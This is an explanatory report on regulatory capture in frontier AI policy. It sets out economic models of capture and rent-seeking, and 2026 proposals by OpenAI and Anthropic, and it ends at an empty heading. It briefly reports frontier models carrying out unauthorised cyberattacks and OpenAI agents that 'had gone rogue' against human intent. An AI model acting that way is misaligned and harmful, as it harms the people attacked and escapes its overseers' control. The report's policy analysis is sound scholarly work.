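# Regulatory capture and safety spending by dominant AI developers

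## What regulatory capture is and which kinds of spending are at issue

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry deliberately steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. The idea grew out of the study of older industries such as railways and airlines. Since 2023, critics have applied it to the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems, including OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude). These companies have asked governments to regulate their products and have offered to help write the rules.

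An AI developer sheltered by regulation spends some of its money on lobbyists and election campaigns, some on meeting rules, and some on making its systems less dangerous. Economic models of regulated industries predict that a sheltered firm will spend heavily to keep its shelter and may use more resources than its output requires. These models alone do not establish whether a sheltered AI developer would spend freely on safety work or neglect it.

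### What counts as capture

*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, defines regulatory capture broadly enough that any special interest group can be the beneficiary. The narrower definition used here applies only when a rule serves the public worse than a workable alternative would, the regulated industry gains from it, and that industry made some effort to bring it about.

Lobbying alone does not meet that test, because a lobbyist may fail, or may persuade an official of something true. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, collected opinions on how far AI companies should shape their own rules. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that governments know too little about AI to ask the right questions, and that rules written without the industry's expertise could do harm. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, agreed that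 officials should gather information from companies, but wanted the companies to be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author".

Regulatory capture can happen without corruption, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes in passing. This matters in AI because most of the people who understand the product work for the companies that sell it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, notes that agencies lack the expertise to regulate new technologies alone and so turn to the industry's experts. Officials can come to see a problem as those experts do without anyone paying a bribe or breaking a law.

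Capture is hardest to distinguish from a company benefiting from a good rule. Suppose a government orders every developer of powerful models to test whether those models can help someone build a biological weapon. A company that already has a testing team gains an advantage over one that has none. If the tests prevent enough harm to justify their expense, the public benefits too, and this is not capture. So a company's profit from a rule is weak evidence of capture. Stronger evidence would be a provision that helps the company without improving safety, along with a record of the company asking for it.

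Capture can make rules looser or tighter. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the American offshore-drilling regulator let BP and other companies drill in the Gulf of Mexico without legally required environmental permits. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, was instead too restrictive, never approving a new major carrier in 40 years, according to Townhall's opinion article *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). A developer that campaigns for strict rules could therefore be seeking protection from competition. However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* casts doubt on whether large technology firms usually do this, since they have more often turned existing rules to their advantage than sought new ones.

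Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objects to the word "capture" because he thinks big business has no need to capture regulations it created. The definition above still covers his case, because it depends on who bent the rule, not on whether an independent regulator existed first.

### Externalities, licences, thresholds and rents

The public-interest argument for regulating AI starts from an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who are neither buying nor selling. If an AI system breaks into a stranger's computers, the stranger bears the damage, and the developer has too little reason to prevent it unless a court or a rule makes the developer pay. Frontier models had already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks by December 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*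 (2026).

One possible remedy is a licence, which a company must hold before it may build or sell something and which an authority can refuse or withdraw. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a demanding version. Under Jayapal's framework, which she has not yet introduced as a bill, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Each charter would need reapproval every ten years, and executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

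A threshold is the level, usually of computing power or revenue, above which a rule applies to a developer. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 contains an example, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note, summarises: the rules would reach only companies whose models are very large and whose finances pass one of two marks, either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Critics sometimes run licences and thresholds together. Townhall, for instance, warns of an approval process keyed to model size that Anthropic would clear and startups would not. But a size threshold exempts the startup. What shuts a startup out is an approval that it must obtain and cannot afford, and in Jayapal's framework the $1 billion line decides who grants the charter, not who needs one. (A startup that expects to grow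 will still have the threshold in view.)

A rent is profit above what is needed to keep a firm in business, and the rents at issue here are those that a rule protects. Suppose investors would keep funding a developer for a 10 percent return, but a licence that delays its rivals lets it earn 15 percent. On $20 billion of capital, the rent is $1 billion a year. The developer would rather pay several hundred million dollars a year than lose the licence. Economists call that payment rent-seeking if it produces nothing of value to anyone else.

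### From Altman's testimony to the proposals of 2026

The AI version of the argument dates fairly exactly from 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee. The Senate Judiciary Committee published the record of the hearing as *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do if they were in charge, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also proposed safety standards based on specific tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts. The industry was already divided on this. Christina Montgomery of IBM at first opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

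The warning about capture came in the same hearing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, described a system in which officials appear to act, little changes, and only big companies can bear the burden. Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to watch, and he proposed letting injured people sue instead. Neither man accused Altman of scheming, and Marcus, who also supported creating an agency, vouched for his sincerity. Before Marcus named capture, Altman had already said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and not on startups or open-source projects.

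The testimony can be read as evidence for or against capture. A theory of capture would lead one to expect a market leader to ask for licensing but not, at least in its simplest version, to ask that smaller rivals be spared. The second request is weak evidence against capture, though, because the leader gave up nothing by making it.

OpenAI later changed what it was asking for. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, urging him to harmonise the state's rules with national standards and warning of a "patchwork" of state laws. By June 2026, according to Leodex's *Sam Altman pitches post-development AI regulation to Capitol Hill*, Altman was asking for compulsory evaluations without the prior approval that is central to a licence. Leodex is a minor news site, so its report deserves some caution. A month later Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer,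 presented state laws as a route to a national standard in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

The firmest call came on 9 September 2026, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. The rules would bind a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories, and he wrote that they should not entrench incumbents. He did not ask for a licence, but The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists evaluation gates before deployment among the requirements, and such a gate can work much like a licence. Recent events also offer a plainer explanation for the timing than a search for protection. Shah, in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, connected the call to incidents in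 which OpenAI's own agents had gone rogue, and Lehane wrote that a recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to back some state bills it had earlier declined to endorse.

Anthropic faced the same accusation within days. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that the leading companies slow down together and give outside evaluators desks in their offices. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied that if the companies insisted on their own framework, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", according to Townhall. Noah (2026), who supports regulation, was also wary of the companies. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, he called Trump a fool for seeing no need for rules, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

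By November Anthropic had shared a draft bill with members of Congress, which helps show what rules one company would choose for itself. According to Baker Botts, the bill includes model tests, published safety plans, incident reports and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge. The bill would also override some state laws.

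That power is much weaker than the licensing Altman endorsed in 2023, because the government must win a court order, whereas a licence requires the developer to obtain permission. A critic should focus on the high bar and the override of state law, though the draft's limit to the largest developers counts in its favour. Congress may write something different, since Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds that members of both parties support compulsory risk frameworks for frontier developers.

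### Which developers are dominant

A dominant developer is an AI company with enough market share, capital or technical lead to affect both prices and rules. Altman told the senators that few companies would be able to train true frontier models because of the resources required. Concentrated industries often have this kind of barrier to entry.

The word "dominant" only partly fits the AI companies of 2026. Townhall calls Anthropic and OpenAI "the two dominant firms", but the Associated Press reports that the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined theirs in signing a voluntary AI accord with Trump in September, and several of these companies sell competing models. Townhall also puts openly released models about four months behind the best closed ones, and it is hard to charge monopoly prices with so short a lead. This report therefore uses "dominant developer" to mean a member of the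 leading group. Such a company may influence rules more easily than prices. Members that share an interest in keeping out newcomers can still fight over a rule that hurts one of them.

The developers' finances also make the label harder to apply. Townhall states, without giving its sources, that Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025 and that OpenAI is on track to lose about $14 billion in 2026, while Meta made a profit of more than $60 billion in 2025. If those figures are roughly right, Anthropic and OpenAI have no rent to spend. They spend capital from investors who expect profits later, and a rule that protected those profits could attract more capital now. Meta can pay for lobbyists or safety researchers from profits that no AI rule protects.

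### Influence, compliance and safety spending

Influence spending is money for lobbying, election campaigns, advocacy groups and policy staff. Compliance spending is money used to meet a rule and prove that the company has met it. Safety spending is money, staff time and computing power used to lower the chance or size of harm, whether or not a rule requires it. The definitions of compliance and safety spending overlap by design, because a rule may require measures that reduce harm.

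| Item | Main kind | When it also belongs to another kind |
|---|---|---|
| A lobbyist | Influence | Compliance, for any hours spent explaining existing rules to the company's staff |
| An election donation | Influence | Hardly ever |
| A published safety framework | Safety, if it binds the company's decisions | Compliance, once a law requires it; influence, if it serves as a model for the law |
| An external audit | Compliance, where a law requires it | Safety, if the auditor can find faults and the company must fix them |
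| A test for weapons knowledge | Safety | Compliance, once a law requires it |
| Basic alignment research | Safety | Influence, if the company publicises it mainly to win over legislators |

A spending item can change from one kind to the other while the work stays the same. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of how companies handle AI ethics internally, points to privacy and civil rights law, where financial and legal liability turned "nice to have" practices into "must haves". Anthropic's draft bill would do the same to the framework, the audit and the weapons test. When such a law took effect, recorded compliance spending would jump, though the laboratories might run no extra tests, and adding the two kinds of spending together would count the same money twice.

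Spending on a safety framework, in which a developer states which dangers it will test for and how it will respond, can belong to all three kinds at once. In a related case, Lehane says openly that OpenAI is building its own system for reporting incidents in which a model acts against human intent, and that it hopes the system will inform federal policy. This isn't improper, but it means that part of the system's cost buys influence over the eventual rule.

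A friendly auditor can satisfy an audit rule without making anything safer. Sacks disputes the independence of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models and that Amodei named as a suitable outside evaluator, saying it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Even a strict auditor's job is getting harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight becomes more difficult as models become more powerful.

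Even alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, which looks like the purest safety spending on the list, has commercial value, because a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell. Lobbying, conversely, can serve safety. A company could truthfully say that its lobbyist is working for a law that will prevent disasters. Her salary should still count as influence spending, because otherwise every company could classify its political budget as safety.

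In doubtful cases, it helps to ask whether the company would stop paying if the rule disappeared, and whether it would stop if legislators and the public could not see the work. Spending that would continue under both conditions is safety spending in the strict sense. Outsiders cannot run either test, although a change in the law sometimes comes close to the first.

### The question in two rival forms

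On one view, protected profits pay for more safety, so the public gets some benefit in return for the rent that dominant developers collect. Competition makes companies hurry. Marcus told the senators, for example, that competition between search engines had forced Alphabet, Google's parent, to rush out products and play down safety. A developer with less fear of rivals could test for longer before release and keep researchers on problems that earn nothing. Altman also saw a benefit in having few leaders, because regulators have fewer companies to watch.

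On the other view, protected profits pay for influence and paperwork. Those profits depend on the rule, so the company's best investment is in keeping the rule, followed by work that counts as compliance. Further spending on safety brings little return, because a protected company has less reason to fear losing customers to a safer rival. Marcus's description of burdens without results fits this view.

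The two views can each be right about different parts of a budget, and total safety spending could rise while the useful part shrank. But when a developer's market becomes more protected, the first view predicts more safety work beyond what rules require, while the second predicts the same amount or less. The effect of protection is hard to observe in the events of 2026 because danger was also growing. According to Lehane, OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and its isolation of research systems that year. Its agents had already gone rogue, so it had reason to do this with or without a protected market.

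## How a regulated company gains influence over its rules

A developer can have a protected market only if someone in government agrees to protect it. Economists have explained that agreement in several ways. George Stigler described a trade in which industries give politicians votes and money in exchange for protection. Sam Peltzman added consumers, whose anger limits what an industry can get. In Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's model, an agency may know things about a company that the legislature does not, and the company gains if the agency keeps quiet. None of these economists developed their models with AI in mind, so the models need some adapting to apply to it.

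### Favours in return for votes and money

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. The article became the standard reference for the idea of regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that it does not contain the phrase "regulatory capture".

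Stigler began with the state's power to compel people, which no company has. An industry might want the state to use that power to subsidize it, keep out new competitors, fix prices, or hold back substitutes for its product and promote products used with it. Butter producers wanted to suppress margarine, and airlines supported federal money for airports. An AI developer might similarly want limits on openly released models, which compete with its own, and public help building power plants.

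Stigler thought a powerful industry would usually rather have control over entry than cash, because it would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer that the money attracted. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion a year or more. Entry control in trucking cut the number of licensed interstate truckers from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew enormously. The closest equivalent in AI would be the licence that Altman proposed in 2023.

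Railways were losing freight to trucks and pushed for state limits on truck weight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but 14,000 pounds if it served just one. Protecting roads can't explain the difference, because a heavy truck does the same damage on either kind of route. Across the 48 states, Stigler found stricter limits where railways had more to lose from trucks. He also found looser limits where roads were better, as a government that cared about its roads would choose. Both private and public interests seem to have shaped these rules.

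Industries offer politicians votes, campaign money and party workers in return for such favours. Voters could in principle refuse the bargain, but they rarely have a reason to study it. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $10 a year and brings five companies $180 million each. The public loses $1 billion and the companies gain $900 million, but a household has little reason to spend an evening reading about a $10 loss, while each company can afford a department to work on the rule. A politician who refuses several such industries will have all of them working to elect someone else.

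Stigler thought it plausible that the more concentrated an industry is, the more it can invest in a campaign for legislation. When thousands of firms would benefit from a law, each is tempted to let the others pay for the campaign. The few companies at the frontier of AI should find it easier to share the cost, at least where they agree.

Two of Stigler's other observations suggest limits on what dominant firms can win. First, small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. When the government gave out oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, while the largest received 3.8 percent. Altman's request that regulators spare startups therefore fits Stigler's full theory better than the simple story in which a leader tries to crush small rivals. Second, organised customers resist rules that would raise prices. American states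 with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later, presumably because farmers did not want to pay more for them. Banks and software companies that buy AI services in bulk would have the same motive to fight a rule that raised prices.

Stigler's own statistical evidence for his theory was weak. He tried to predict when states would first license 11 occupations, using the size of each occupation and the share of its members in large cities. These two factors explained between 1 and 33 percent of the variation, depending on the occupation, and more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant. He acknowledged that the results were not robust. The theory has lasted because of its logic and many later cases, but even its admirers now draw a modest conclusion from it. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) calls the evidence of political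 distortion overwhelming but rejects the inference that regulation is always worse than the problem it is meant to fix.

### Why the industry does not get everything

Regulated prices are often below the monopoly level, where they would be if politicians simply sold regulation to the highest bidder. Peltzman explained this in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) by assuming that a regulator wants political support from both consumers and the industry.

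Write the regulator's support as M(p, π), where p is the price and π is the industry's profit. Support falls when the price rises and increases when profit rises. Profit itself depends on the price, so π = f(p). If the regulator raises the price slightly, support changes by

M_p + M_π × f′(p)

Here M_p is the support lost to a higher price, a negative number. M_π is the support gained from an extra dollar of profit, and f′(p) is the extra profit that a slightly higher price brings. At the regulator's best price the two effects cancel, which gives

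f′(p) = −M_p / M_π

The right-hand side is positive, so raising the price slightly above the regulator's choice would still increase profit. A monopolist would keep raising the price until f′(p) reached zero, so the regulated price is below the monopoly price. It is also above the competitive price, where profit is zero, if the first dollars of profit win more support from the industry than they lose among consumers.

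A regulator who wants support from both the industry and consumers will almost always give consumers something, because profit hardly changes near the monopoly price. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. A monopolist would charge $60 and earn $1,600, while competition would push the price down to $20. Let the regulator's support equal profit minus k times the price, where k measures how much consumers care about the price. With k at 20, the regulator gets the most support by choosing a price of $50. Consumers then save $10 per unit compared with the monopoly price, while the industry's profit falls by only $100, to $1,500.

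Public attention raises k. When k is 60, the regulator's best price is $30 and profit drops to $700, and when k reaches 80, the industry loses all its protection. A scandal or a consumer campaign can therefore change a rule substantially even if nobody at the agency changes their mind about the industry.

Peltzman also concluded that regulation should be most attractive in industries that would otherwise be close to monopoly or close to perfect competition, because consumers have a lot to gain in the first case and producers in the second. In an industry between the two, where several large firms compete, prices may already be near the compromise a regulator would choose between consumers and producers. Frontier AI looks more like this middle case, which is a reason to expect developers to fight harder over other parts of the rules than over anything resembling price control.

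For AI safety, p could stand for the risk that the public bears. If taking more risk saves the developer money, up to a point, the same algebra leads to a rule that allows less risk than the developer would like but leaves some that it could afford to remove. However, consumers see a price every time they pay it, whereas they may not see a risk until something goes wrong. In quiet years k would therefore be close to zero, and after an accident it could jump. On this reading, the AI cyberattacks of 2026 made stricter rules more likely whatever the developers wanted, and a developer that asked for regulation in September may have been trying to get the best terms still available. It may also have been alarmed, and the model cannot separate the two motives.

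### What the agency knows and the legislature does not

Legislators, like voters, fail to see risks. They depend on an agency for most of what they know about a regulated company, and *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) builds a theory of capture around that dependence.

Their model has a company, an agency and a legislature, which they call Congress. The company has either naturally low costs or naturally high ones, and it can also reduce its costs by working harder. Congress sees the final cost but not the reason for it. So a low-cost company can take things easy, report the costs of a high-cost company and collect the payment meant for a high-cost company's hard work. The effort it saves is its rent. In symbols,

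Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ)

where e is the effort Congress expects from a high-cost company, ψ is the burden of that effort, and Δβ is the cost advantage of the low-cost company. The more effort Congress expects from high-cost companies, the more a low-cost company gains by pretending to be one.

The agency sometimes discovers the company's true costs. If it finds proof that they are low, it can show Congress, and the company loses its rent, or it can say that it found nothing. The agency cannot invent evidence, so the company can buy only its silence.

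In the 1988 working-paper version by Laffont and Tirole, the payment is seldom a bribe. Officials may hope for a job with the company, or have friends there, or simply enjoy a quiet life because the company does not criticise them in public. Such favours are an inefficient way to pay someone. If a benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the company 1 + λ dollars, Congress can keep the agency honest only if

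(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ(e)

where s₁ is the agency's income when it produces proof and s₀ its income when it reports nothing. Suppose silence is worth $100 million to the company and each dollar of benefit to officials costs it $4. Congress must then pay the agency at least $25 million more for proof than for an empty report.

No legislature pays its inspectors like that. The alternative is to make the agency's silence less valuable to the company by lowering e, the effort Congress demands from a high-cost company. Congress also reimburses more of that company's costs, so a low-cost company gains less by pretending to have high costs. This makes regulation less efficient but makes collusion easier to prevent. The threat of capture can therefore do damage even when no capture occurs. In the model's solution, the company pays the agency nothing, but the public still loses from the weaker incentives.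 Laffont and Tirole compare actual collusion to the tip of an iceberg, whose larger part consists of rules that exist only to prevent it.

Their results also contradict the idea that the highest bidder wins. A group has more power when it benefits from the legislature's ignorance than when it benefits from disclosure, because the only favor an agency can offer is to withhold information. Consumers want high output and low prices, so they gain from disclosure and have no reason to pay the agency. Environmentalists can gain from secrecy, because a legislature that doesn't know the company's costs sets weaker incentives, and the company then produces less and pollutes less. A stronger environmental group can therefore leave the low-cost company with a higher rent, though this assumes that the government cannot shut the company down. An AI parallel would be a developer that exaggerates the cost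 of safety to avoid a rule, and a campaign group that accepts the exaggeration because it makes AI look uneconomic, since neither would want an agency to publish the true figure.

The model's weakest assumption is that Congress cares only about general welfare, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification. Where developers also fund election campaigns, Stigler's account describes the legislature better, and a developer can put pressure on both the legislature and the regulator.

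### Withheld results from tests of AI models

In AI, the hidden fact could be the true cost of a safety measure. Suppose a developer tells legislators that isolating its research systems from the internet would cost $500 million, when its engineers expect to do it for $50 million. A government engineer who has worked alongside them might know the lower estimate. If she says nothing, the legislature may drop the requirement, which would save the developer money.

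The hidden fact could also be a test result. An agency might learn that an AI model gives useful help with a biological weapon, but report that its tests were inconclusive. Such a result is easier to hide than the evidence in Laffont and Tirole's model, which they assume is hard evidence, like a set of accounts, that either exists or does not. Results on dangerous capabilities depend on how testers phrase the questions, how long they try and what tools they give the AI model, so an official who wants to avoid trouble can describe a worrying result as an artefact of the method, and may even believe it.

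Developers often run safety tests themselves and report the results to the agency, so they can omit a bad result without needing the agency to keep it quiet. If a bad result can delay a release, a developer also has a reason to test less, because each additional test carries that risk. Regulating based on test results without requiring a minimum amount of testing could therefore reduce spending on these tests.

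The agency's budget matters for the same reason. Laffont and Tirole treat the chance that the agency discovers the truth as fixed, but suggest that the agency's budget for investigation determines it. A company that persuaded Congress to cut that budget would keep its secret more often, without influencing any inspectors. In this model, an agency that never learns anything can't be captured, because it has nothing to withhold, but the company still benefits greatly from the agency's ignorance.

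*AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (Metcalf, 2025), which Dickinson cites, names unequal information, rapid innovation and concentrated resources as the three reasons why AI is prone to capture. The last two make the first worse, because an agency's knowledge goes out of date quickly and few people outside the leading companies can afford to update it.

### What interviews and news articles have found

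The models explain why a developer would want influence. How developers seek it is an empirical question, and most of the relevant conversations are private. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) therefore draws on 17 interviews with people close to the process: congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most worked in the United States. The interviewers, who held these conversations in January and February 2024, showed each person a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

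| Channel | What it means | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering debate towards some problems and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Taking part directly in policymaking, for instance by lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing the researchers on whom officials rely | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials get to know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' respect for prestigious people | 7 |
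| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

Agenda-setting and information management are forms of what Wei and colleagues call information capture, in which a company shapes the facts and questions that reach officials. Laffont and Tirole's withheld result is an example. Cultural capture is harder to pin down. Officials may come to share the assumptions of the people they regulate because they admire them or have the same friends or background. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) suggests that social media strengthens this effect, because AI scientists with large followings can shape a public debate that policymakers also read, but adds that researchers still need to find out how popularity affects actual regulation.

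Interviews are a good way to discover channels that leave no public record, but they cannot measure how strong a channel is. A count of 15 means that the subject came up in 15 interviews. Because the researchers supplied the list of channels, some interviewees may have recognised one they wouldn't have thought of themselves. The researchers also excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI, which protected the study from self-serving answers but left out the people who know what the companies intended.

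Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, although many worried about its influence. This judgement is milder than the table might suggest. The interviewees mainly feared weak rules or no rules at all, whereas people who discuss AI capture publicly tend to follow Stigler and worry about strict rules that protect incumbents. On this evidence, a test of capture based only on barriers to entry would miss most of what worried the interviewees.

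In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture from earlier research and media reports, then marked each appearance of a mechanism in 100 news articles. They used 25 articles to check the list and 75 from Reuters to count how often the mechanisms appeared. They found 249 instances in total, about two and a half per article. The most common categories were influence over public discussion and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The argument that regulation stifles innovation was among the most frequent justifications.

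An advantage of this method is that others can read the same articles and dispute the coding. But it counts only what journalists wrote about. An open letter from hundreds of chief executives is more likely to be reported than a private phone call, so the totals may reflect Reuters' coverage as much as the industry's conduct. The list also includes conduct that is not capture in the narrower sense, which requires a change to a rule. For example, a company that trains a model on copyrighted books may be breaking the law without changing it. The researchers say that the study does not try to measure how far capture occurs, so their call to treat it as an emergency rests more on the wider literature than on the 249 instances.

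The interviews and the articles both rank influence over debate at or near the top. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because talk is the easiest kind of influence for outsiders to notice. Birhane and colleagues cite some separate evidence, a count by Barakat (2024) of quotations in the *New York Times*, in which 67 percent came from representatives of commercial technology companies and 6 percent from civil society.

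### Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof

People disagree about whether AI regulation is captured partly because they define capture differently. *Regulatory Capture*, Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the field, gives two definitions. The broad one, which Dickinson quotes, is the process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". The narrow one is a regulated monopoly's manipulation of the agency that is supposed to control it. AI policy is clearly captured in the broad sense, because developers have affected it, but almost every other organised group has affected policy too, so the word used this way tells us little.

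Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a higher standard for proving capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). An accuser must define the public interest in terms that a critic could challenge. The accuser must also show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused much of the shift. Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does good but less than it should. The remedy for weak capture is to repair the rule, so proving capture does not by itself justify deregulation.

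The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Birhane and colleagues, industry took part in the drafting, and the text became weaker at each stage until human rights protections were optional.

The Act's stated purpose is a fairly obvious benchmark. It includes a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and an optional protection appears to fall short of that. A defender of the code could answer that the Act also aims to promote the use of AI, and that a code protects nobody if developers refuse to sign it. Someone alleging capture would have to show that the stricter draft was workable.

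The change also suits developers, since optional duties are cheaper than compulsory ones. It is hard to show who caused it. Companies took part in the drafting, so they had an opportunity and perhaps wanted something, but this does not prove that they asked for this change or that the drafters made it for them. European politicians had their own motives. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had called for deregulation, and German authorities wanted their country to stay attractive to technology companies. Lobbying or ordinary worry about economic growth may have created those motives.

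So there is reason to suspect weak capture in the code, but no proof yet. Dated comments from the companies could settle the matter. If drafters weakened the clauses that companies had attacked but left alone equally expensive clauses that nobody had contested, the companies' influence would be the best explanation. The same comparison would work for the AI Act itself. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described industry attempts to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold for advanced ones. Those attempts are evidence of intent, but they don't show that the companies changed the law.

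### Industry expertise and licensed private regulators

Vivek Chilukuri's point that regulators need the industry's expertise is a reply to each of these accounts. Wei and colleagues agree that some participation by companies is inevitable and desirable. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, an agency that refused to talk to developers would discover the truth less often, and the companies could keep their secrets without offering the agency anything in return.

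The reply is right about access to information, but it does not show that officials must take a company's word. If an agency can repeat a developer's test, it can use the developer's knowledge without having to trust the developer. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for AI research, stronger transparency and ethics requirements, and easier access to policymaking for civil society. Building technical expertise in government would be expensive because governments would have to compete with AI companies for the same engineers.

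Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose another solution in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of harm, and license private companies to work out how to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to buy the services of one of these private regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw their licences. Private firms can pay engineers more than a ministry can, and they can change their methods without waiting for new legislation. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so one author of this proposal also helps to run a company that it would regulate.)

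If AI developers can choose their regulator, they may choose the most lenient one, and regulators may compete for their business by being lenient. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which prefers private governance to a central government regulator, observes that capture is especially likely in complex technical fields. Private AI regulators work in such a field, and their income depends on keeping the developers they regulate as clients.

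*Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, examines how a government might pay private regulators. It uses a model in which companies and regulators gradually copy the most successful strategies. In the model, rewarding regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour worked badly. Companies adjust to how closely regulators are looking, and when companies behave well, a careful regulator earns no rewards and has little reason to invest in better tests. The researchers instead recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays regulators by default but withholds the money when it finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected.

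This has the same structure as Laffont and Tirole's bargain, with the private regulator in the agency's place, and the same calculation applies. Suppose a developer would give a lenient regulator extra business worth $20 million in profit, and the government discovers one in ten of the dangers that regulators overlook. Leniency is then profitable unless the regulator would lose more than $200 million each time it is caught. Few testing firms have that much to lose. A smaller penalty would be enough if the government caught more of the mistakes, but it would need its own skilled testers to do that.

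## How much a dominant developer gains from political spending

How much a company should spend on influence depends on how much it stands to lose and how much its opponents will spend. Gordon Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980) presents a simple model of both, which economists still use as a starting point. The model explains why a dominant company would outspend a newcomer, but it predicts much more spending than AI companies report, even after the record sums of 2026.

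### The Tullock contest

Suppose two companies want opposite decisions from a regulator, and each spends money to get its way. In a Tullock contest, a company's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If company 1 spends x₁ and company 2 spends x₂, company 1's chance is

x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)

This works like a raffle in which every dollar buys one ticket. The loser gets no money back.

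Company 1's stake, V₁, is the difference between its profit if it wins and its profit if it loses. On average it gains

V₁ × x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − x₁

It should keep spending until another dollar would add only a dollar to its expected winnings. Setting the derivative of this expression to zero gives that point, and doing the same for company 2 gives a matching condition:

V₁x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)² = 1 and V₂x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)² = 1

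Both fractions equal 1 and have the same denominator, so V₁x₂ = V₂x₁, which means that the companies spend in proportion to their stakes. Replacing x₂ with x₁V₂/V₁ in company 1's condition gives

x₁ = V₁²V₂ / (V₁ + V₂)²

Swapping the labels gives company 2's spending, and company 1's chance of winning comes to V₁/(V₁ + V₂).

Now suppose an AI developer has a market to itself and earns $150 million a year. If a newcomer gets the licence it has applied for, the two will compete and earn $50 million each. The incumbent stands to lose $100 million and the newcomer to gain $50 million, so the incumbent spends $22.2 million, the newcomer spends $11.1 million, and the incumbent wins two times in three.

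After paying for its campaign, the incumbent gains $44.4 million on average, while the newcomer gains only $5.6 million. If the newcomer also had to spend $6 million to open a Washington office before it could lobby, it would do better not to lobby, and the incumbent could then win with very little spending.

### Why the incumbent has more to lose

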